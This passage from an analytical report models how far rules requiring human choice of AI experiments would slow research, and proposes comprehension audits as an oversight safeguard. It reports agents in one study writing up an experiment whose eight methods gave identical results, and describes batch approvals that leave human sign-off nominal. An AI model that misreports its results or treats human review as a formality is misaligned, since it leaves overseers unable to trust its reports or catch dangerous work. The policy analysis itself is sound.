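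Forethought's estimates of that return mostly compare software progress with the growth in human researchers. Epoch AI objected that compute for experiments was also growing and contributed to the progress. It found that counting this compute cuts the estimated returns by about a factor of three. A return of 1.5 would become 0.5, which would mean a slowdown instead of an explosion. Epoch AI therefore called for experiments that deliberately vary researchers' compute, as Cunningham and colleagues later did. Their calculation already counts compute as part of research effort, and its return of 1 is exactly the threshold between a slowdown and an explosion.

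Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition that explicitly includes human review. He compares the extra research productivity from a better model with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Only a fraction of the potential gain reaches a working successor model, because some work fails evaluation or waits for chips or a reviewer. If the potential gain is 1.5 times what is needed to offset the growing difficulty, at least two-thirds of it has to reach the successor for improvements to amplify each other.

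The fraction doesn't depend directly on how autonomous the AI is. People can stay closely involved without lowering it much if they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, and a fully autonomous system will have a low fraction if its results don't hold up. Burtsev notes that human review can become a bottleneck as the volume of work rises, even if it wasn't one before.

In his model, the overall speed of research doesn't determine whether improvements amplify each other. A laboratory with plenty of chips and staff can progress quickly without a self-sustaining loop, and such a loop can also exist in a laboratory that progresses too slowly for anyone to notice. The time between generations of models also limits how fast the effect can grow. If each improvement produces 1.5 times its own effect in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect can grow at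 most 1.5-fold every six months, no matter how fast the agents work in between.

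## How much speed would a rule requiring human choice cost?

Human review can become a bottleneck without anyone intending it. An autonomy rule would create one on purpose. To see what that costs, compare a laboratory where people must choose the experiments with one that lets AI choose them. If both have the same chips and the same agents to write the code, then

relative speed = (value of people's choices ÷ value of AI's choices) × share of possible experiments that people specify in time

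The value of a choice is the progress that an average chosen experiment brings. The share is 100% when people specify enough experiments to keep the chips busy. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Value of people's choices relative to AI's | Share of experiments people specify | Relative speed under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose better and keep up | 1.25 | 100% | 1.25 |
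| Choices are equal, but people fall behind | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| AI chooses twice as well, and people keep up | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

When people choose experiments better than AI, a well-run laboratory would let them keep choosing, so the rule wouldn't slow it down. The rule would speed up only a laboratory that would otherwise have handed the choice to AI too early, perhaps to keep up with a competitor. The slowdowns in the other two cases multiply. If AI chose twice as well as people, and people specified only 60% as many experiments, the laboratory would work at 30% of the speed it would reach with AI choosing.

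People who fall behind may lose less than the share suggests, because they can leave out the weakest experiments. In the earlier example with eight ideas, a perfect judge who ran only the best four kept 82% of the total value.

On fixed problems with a clear score, the best model in *TasteVal* used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. If that advantage carried over to a laboratory's small trials, requiring people to choose them would cut the speed to about 43% of what it would be with the model choosing. People still do better than models on most tests of judgement about research questions, so a rule covering only those questions would slow research little today.

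It is harder to tell whether people keep up, partly because staff differ widely in how much AI work they direct. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000 a day on agents, more than ten times the median. This gap suggests that many researchers have not reached the limit of what a person can direct, although spending on agents isn't the same as choosing experiments.

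### Research questions, small trials and large runs

How much the rule would slow research depends on which decisions it covers. A hypothetical laboratory has 20 teams, each of which takes up a new research question every quarter. Each week, its chips can run 400 small trials, but its staff can make only 50 careful decisions about trials. Its larger runs take three weeks, and the chips reserved for each one sit idle for the two days people need to approve it.

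| What people must choose | Decisions required | Share people keep up with | Relative speed if choices are equal | Relative speed if AI chooses twice as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 80 a year | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every small trial | 400 a week | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Larger runs | One per run | 91% | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The speeds apply to the work each version of the rule covers. Setting research questions causes no delay here, because people can choose the next question while agents finish the current one. The two-day wait for larger runs would also disappear if the laboratory used the chips for other work in the meantime.

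Requiring people to choose every small trial would slow research the most by far, and it covers the decisions where AI has done best in tests. Requiring human approval only for larger runs looks like a better tradeoff. For Kyutai's Moshi, two or three decisions per working day would have covered nearly nine-tenths of the compute. But agents could still find an important new method in small trials that no person had chosen.

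### Approving experiments in batches

Choosing experiments in batches, the remedy given earlier for idle chips, would also greatly reduce the delay caused by the rule about small trials. Suppose people spend half an hour on each of their 50 weekly decisions and choose as well as the AI does.

| Trials per decision | Trials people can specify each week | Relative speed | Human time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
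| 1 | 50 | 0.13 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 200 | 0.5 | 7.5 minutes |
| 8 | 400 | 1 | Under 4 minutes |
| 100 | 400, in four decisions | 1 | 18 seconds |

If people choose trials in batches of eight, the rule causes no delay. They can keep most of their control if the eight trials test one idea at different settings, because a person can understand the idea and leave the settings to an agent. Batches of 100 make the laboratory no faster than batches of eight, but they cut the time people spend choosing from 25 hours a week to two. People are then closer to setting research questions than to choosing experiments, even though the records would still show a human approval for every trial.

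Meta already uses something like this on the models that recommend content to its users. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes changes to these models, ranks them by expected benefit, difficulty, risk and novelty, and writes each one up so that an expert can judge it before the company allocates chips to it. In the supervised mode, a researcher selects the ideas and reviews the implementation, and agents do the rest. Each idea now takes minutes of a researcher's attention instead of hours or days, so a researcher can cover more than a dozen ideas with the attention that one used to require.

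The system doesn't shorten model training, which still takes days. A few minutes of human choice therefore add almost nothing to a cycle of three to seven days, provided that someone is available when the agents need an answer. The system also has a mode that skips the human checkpoints, but Li and colleagues prefer it only for low-risk ideas on models that the agents can already work with, because otherwise it may use training compute on weaker ideas. These are Meta employees' assessments of their own system, but they had good reason to remove the human step if it slowed the work much.

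Where people step in can matter more than how often they do. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents take ten machine learning topics from an idea to a finished paper under seven levels of human involvement. They counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| When people stepped in | Valid papers, out of 10 topics | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 |
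| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| At targeted decision points throughout | 8 | 7 |
| At the end of every phase | 7 | 3 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 3 |

The agents produced only one more acceptable paper than they did alone when people helped choose and design the experiments without checking the results, and five more when people did both. In one of the unsupervised papers, eight statistical methods all gave identical results in an experiment meant to compare them, and the agents wrote it up anyway. In the version with targeted help, a person had told the agents to check that the methods gave different results.

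Ten topics are too few to establish a ranking. Liu and colleagues also give two different counts of the targeted interventions, 6 and 19, so it is unclear how much human work that mode saved. The agents ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, and newer models may need less help. Still, these findings give some reason to doubt that a rule should cover the choice of experiments but not the reading of results.

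### If the AI's taste keeps improving

A laboratory that lets AI choose experiments may make faster progress, which gives it an AI that chooses even better. The AI Futures Model can be used to estimate how quickly the gap between this laboratory and one that requires human choice would grow.

Suppose people and AI choose experiments equally well at the start, and algorithmic efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. Suppose also that the number of chips and the amount of coding stay fixed, and that AI taste improves at the modellers' median rate while people's taste stays the same. The rule would then not slow research on the day it begins.

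| Years after the start | Gain in algorithmic efficiency if AI chooses | Gain if people choose | Research effort under the rule, relative to the other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 times | 2.6 times | 77% |
| 2 | 7.8 times | 5.3 times | 60% |
| 3 | 20 times | 9.6 times | 48% |
| 5 | 108 times | 24 times | 31% |

The laboratory under the rule needs about four and a half years to make the progress the other makes in three. Neither has self-sustaining acceleration at the median values. The gap still grows because improvements become harder to find, and better taste offsets part of that difficulty only in the laboratory without the rule.

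The laboratory under the rule also builds better AI systems, and after three years its AI would have 1.75 times the taste of its human researchers. Dropping the rule could then immediately make its research 1.75 times as fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect this kind of pressure across the economy, as tasks that still require people become bottlenecks and employers look harder for ways to automate them. The rule may therefore be harder to keep in the third year than in the first, especially if a competitor doesn't follow it.

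Human taste might improve as researchers learned from the AI's choices, though Trammell notes at Epoch AI that AI systems can develop research taste much more quickly than people can. People could also choose from a shortlist that the AI prepares. If an AI with perfect judgement narrowed eight ideas to the best two, a person who tossed a coin between them would get, on average, 82% of the value of the best idea. This would satisfy the rule with a fairly small loss, but the person would add nothing to the research, and the AI would do better by making the final choice itself.

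### If people must keep 5% of the work

Thomas Kwa's model for METR gives another estimate of how much the rule would slow research, because AI never takes over all the research in the model. Kwa designed it to be simpler than the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. He assumed that as AI improves, the share of research tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. He chose this assumption to be cautious about the technology, but it also describes a laboratory that has to leave some tasks to people.

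In the model, extra work on one task can't replace work on another, and automated tasks never hold anything up. If AI does a share f of the tasks and people do only the rest, then

research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of researchers and C is compute. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much output responds to labour and compute, respectively. If people keep 5% of the labour, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 20, as under Amdahl's law. Research speeds up by less than that, because labour is only one of its inputs. The table assumes that the two exponents add up to 1 and uses Kwa's range of 0.12 to 0.35 for labour's share of that total.

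| Share of labour that people keep | Maximum output per worker | Speed of research compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 6 times | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1.7 to 5.0 times |

In this model, cutting the human share from 5% to 1% therefore makes research a further 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. The stricter rule, requiring a 5% share, would give up that speedup, which is modest for a fivefold difference in how much work people do. If the exponents add up to only 0.8, the lowest sum Kwa considered, the speedup is smaller still.

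These shares are based on how long the tasks took before AI helped with them. In the earlier 20-day experiment, choosing took two of the researcher's 12 days, or 17%. A rule that made people choose every experiment without AI help would therefore be much stricter than a 5% rule. Setting research questions might take 1%, though nobody has measured it.

The small exponent limits how much the rule would slow research, so the rule is a poor way to slow AI progress. Kwa assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Three years of that growth would raise research output by a factor of roughly 6 to 12 without any change in labour. In his simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even though people always keep some of the work. If the human share would otherwise have fallen to 0.1% by then, holding it at 5% would reduce output by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, which would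 still leave it far higher than it is today.

Kwa's model leaves out the main reason to expect a larger slowdown. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill and counts people's 5% only as a quantity of work, so an AI that made those decisions better would gain nothing beyond the time saved. Kwa says that progress could be faster than the model predicts if AI taste becomes superhuman. Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp better researchers as well as faster ones, and Greenblatt's best guess was a 20-fold speedup. A laboratory that got only the 1.4- to 2.9-fold speedup in the 5% row would be 7 to 14 times slower than that. The two calculations start from different baselines, but most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how much extra thinking can achieve with the same chips.

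### What if the human share can't shrink?

A separate question is whether a fixed human share would stop progress from accelerating by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two ways AI progress can feed back into AI research. Better capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and better efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI has already taken over. In this model, with staff and chips held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if both capability and efficiency improve quickly enough.

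Each improvement fails without the other. If agents become cheaper but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human tasks hold back the research. If agents can do more tasks but are no cheaper to run, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. When AI labour is unlimited, the most research that the staff and the agents can do together is

maximum output = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

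Here L is the output of the human staff, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, no amount of work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If people keep 5% of the tasks, output then can't exceed 20 times L, the same ceiling as in Kwa's model. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 2,200 times L. A higher σ makes sense if plentiful work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human decisions. For example, a person's choice between five experiments matters less if the agents can make the experiments efficient enough to run all five.

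The next table applies Tadepalli's formulas to a laboratory where a rule reserves 5% of the tasks for people. The table gives output as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. The no-rule column assumes that AI can do nearly every task.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Output without the rule | Output under the rule if σ is 0.61 | Output under the rule if σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
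| 100 | 101 | 91 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 514 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1,360 | 20 |

If σ is 0.61, the rule reduces research output by about a tenth when AI labour is 100 times the human staff, by half when it is 1,000 times, and by nearly seven-eighths when it is 10,000 times. If σ is 0, the laboratory loses four-fifths of its output from the start. Estimates from other industries are a doubtful guide to which value is closer to the truth, for the same reasons that they are a doubtful guide to the substitution of labour for chips.

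Tadepalli doesn't model an autonomy rule, so the following is an inference. If a rule permanently fixes the human share, research output has a ceiling however efficient the agents become. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so with fixed staff and chips the growth rate must eventually fall. The rule would therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the long run. But at the baseline σ, the ceiling is so high that the laboratory could accelerate enormously before reaching it.

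A rule that only slowed the decline in the human share would have much less effect. In this model, the slower of the two improvements determines whether progress keeps accelerating, and in Tadepalli's estimates that is usually efficiency. The return on efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, while the return on capability is 3.45. Rules about who does the work would have to cut the return on capability by more than two-thirds to change the long-run outcome. Lowering the return on efficiency by about 6% would be enough, and Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow progress should target efficiency.

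The estimates behind this advice are rough, and the two returns both exceed 1 in only 49% of the simulations. The model also leaves out experiment compute. Including it would slow both laboratories and reduce the speed lost to the rule. The model counts superhuman taste only as a gain in efficiency on a task that AI already does. A rule that reserves the choice of experiments for people would prevent that gain, which increases the speed lost.

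A 5% rule would have no effect until the human share of the work would otherwise fall below 5%, and it is also unclear when that would happen. In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If that length doubles every 131 days, the human share would fall from 50% to 5% in about 11 months. At the growth rates and automation speeds that Kwa assumed for early 2026, the same fall would take 1.7 to 4.8 years.

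### A cheap safeguard or a weak brake

Whether a slowdown is acceptable depends on what the rule is for. Suppose a rule reduces a laboratory's speed by 10%, so that a year's progress takes about 40 days longer. Someone who wants people to stay in charge of AI development could think the rule is worth such a short delay. Someone who wants more time to prepare for powerful AI could consider the rule a failure, because it adds only 40 days.

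A rule requiring human choice is a poor way to slow AI research, even when it causes a large slowdown. Its effect depends on how AI and human taste in experiments compare, which nobody can measure well, and labs can avoid most of the delay without breaking the rule by having people approve experiments in batches. A limit on compute would slow research more predictably.

The case for the rule as a safeguard is stronger, because a person's power to refuse a dangerous run doesn't depend on how long the decision takes. That power may also become more valuable as research speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, and that each decision could carry higher stakes if progress is faster. But having more to review also makes it tempting to approve things without reading them. A rule that barely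 slows research is useful as a safeguard only if the people who approve the work would notice a reason to refuse it.

### Approval without understanding

There are signs that people are reading less of the code they review. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations that publish AI software openly. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%, while the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of its original level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

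There may be fewer comments partly because the code is cleaner, and open projects differ from company laboratories. But Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, describing a similar change there: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The proposed comprehension audits could cover a single experiment or the combined work of hundreds of agents. Auditors study the work in secret, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask team members what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what the team tried and how the work fails. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions.

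The standard is demanding but not impossible to meet. For each important part of the design, the code and the research process, at least one person must show deep understanding. The findings require only good familiarity, and nobody has to explain model behavior that no one in the field can explain. A serious gap in understanding counts as a failure, which pauses the work and every release that depends on it.

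Such audits would discourage large batches. A researcher who spent half an hour reviewing 100 trials could say that a human had approved them all, but might struggle to explain why the team ran them. Half an hour might be enough for eight versions of a single idea. The audits would therefore allow batching that saves time while keeping humans in control, and the rule wouldn't have to specify a maximum batch size.

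The meetings themselves would take very little staff time. If 25% of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 projects chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. With four people in each 90-minute meeting, those audits would take about 100 hours of staff time a quarter, or 0.02% of the working time of 1,000 researchers. If only 5% of projects would fail, the same 99% chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would have to choose projects by warning signs instead of at random.

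The larger delay would come from the time people need to understand the work well enough to pass the audits. Reading most of what their agents write could take even Anthropic's non-technical employees half the working week. If staff had to do that, the audits would slow research far more than a rule about choosing experiments. Good summaries might cut the reading to a fraction of that, but staff would then depend on AI to learn what AI had done. Bodkin and colleagues let people learn from AI before the audit but test them without it, which is a reasonable compromise as long as the summaries are accurate.

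No laboratory has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows how many projects would fail or how much reading it would take to pass. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot that could not stop anything. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and that competition could lead laboratories to weaken the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which is most of what an auditor would need, but neither has agreed to let evaluators test what its staff understand.
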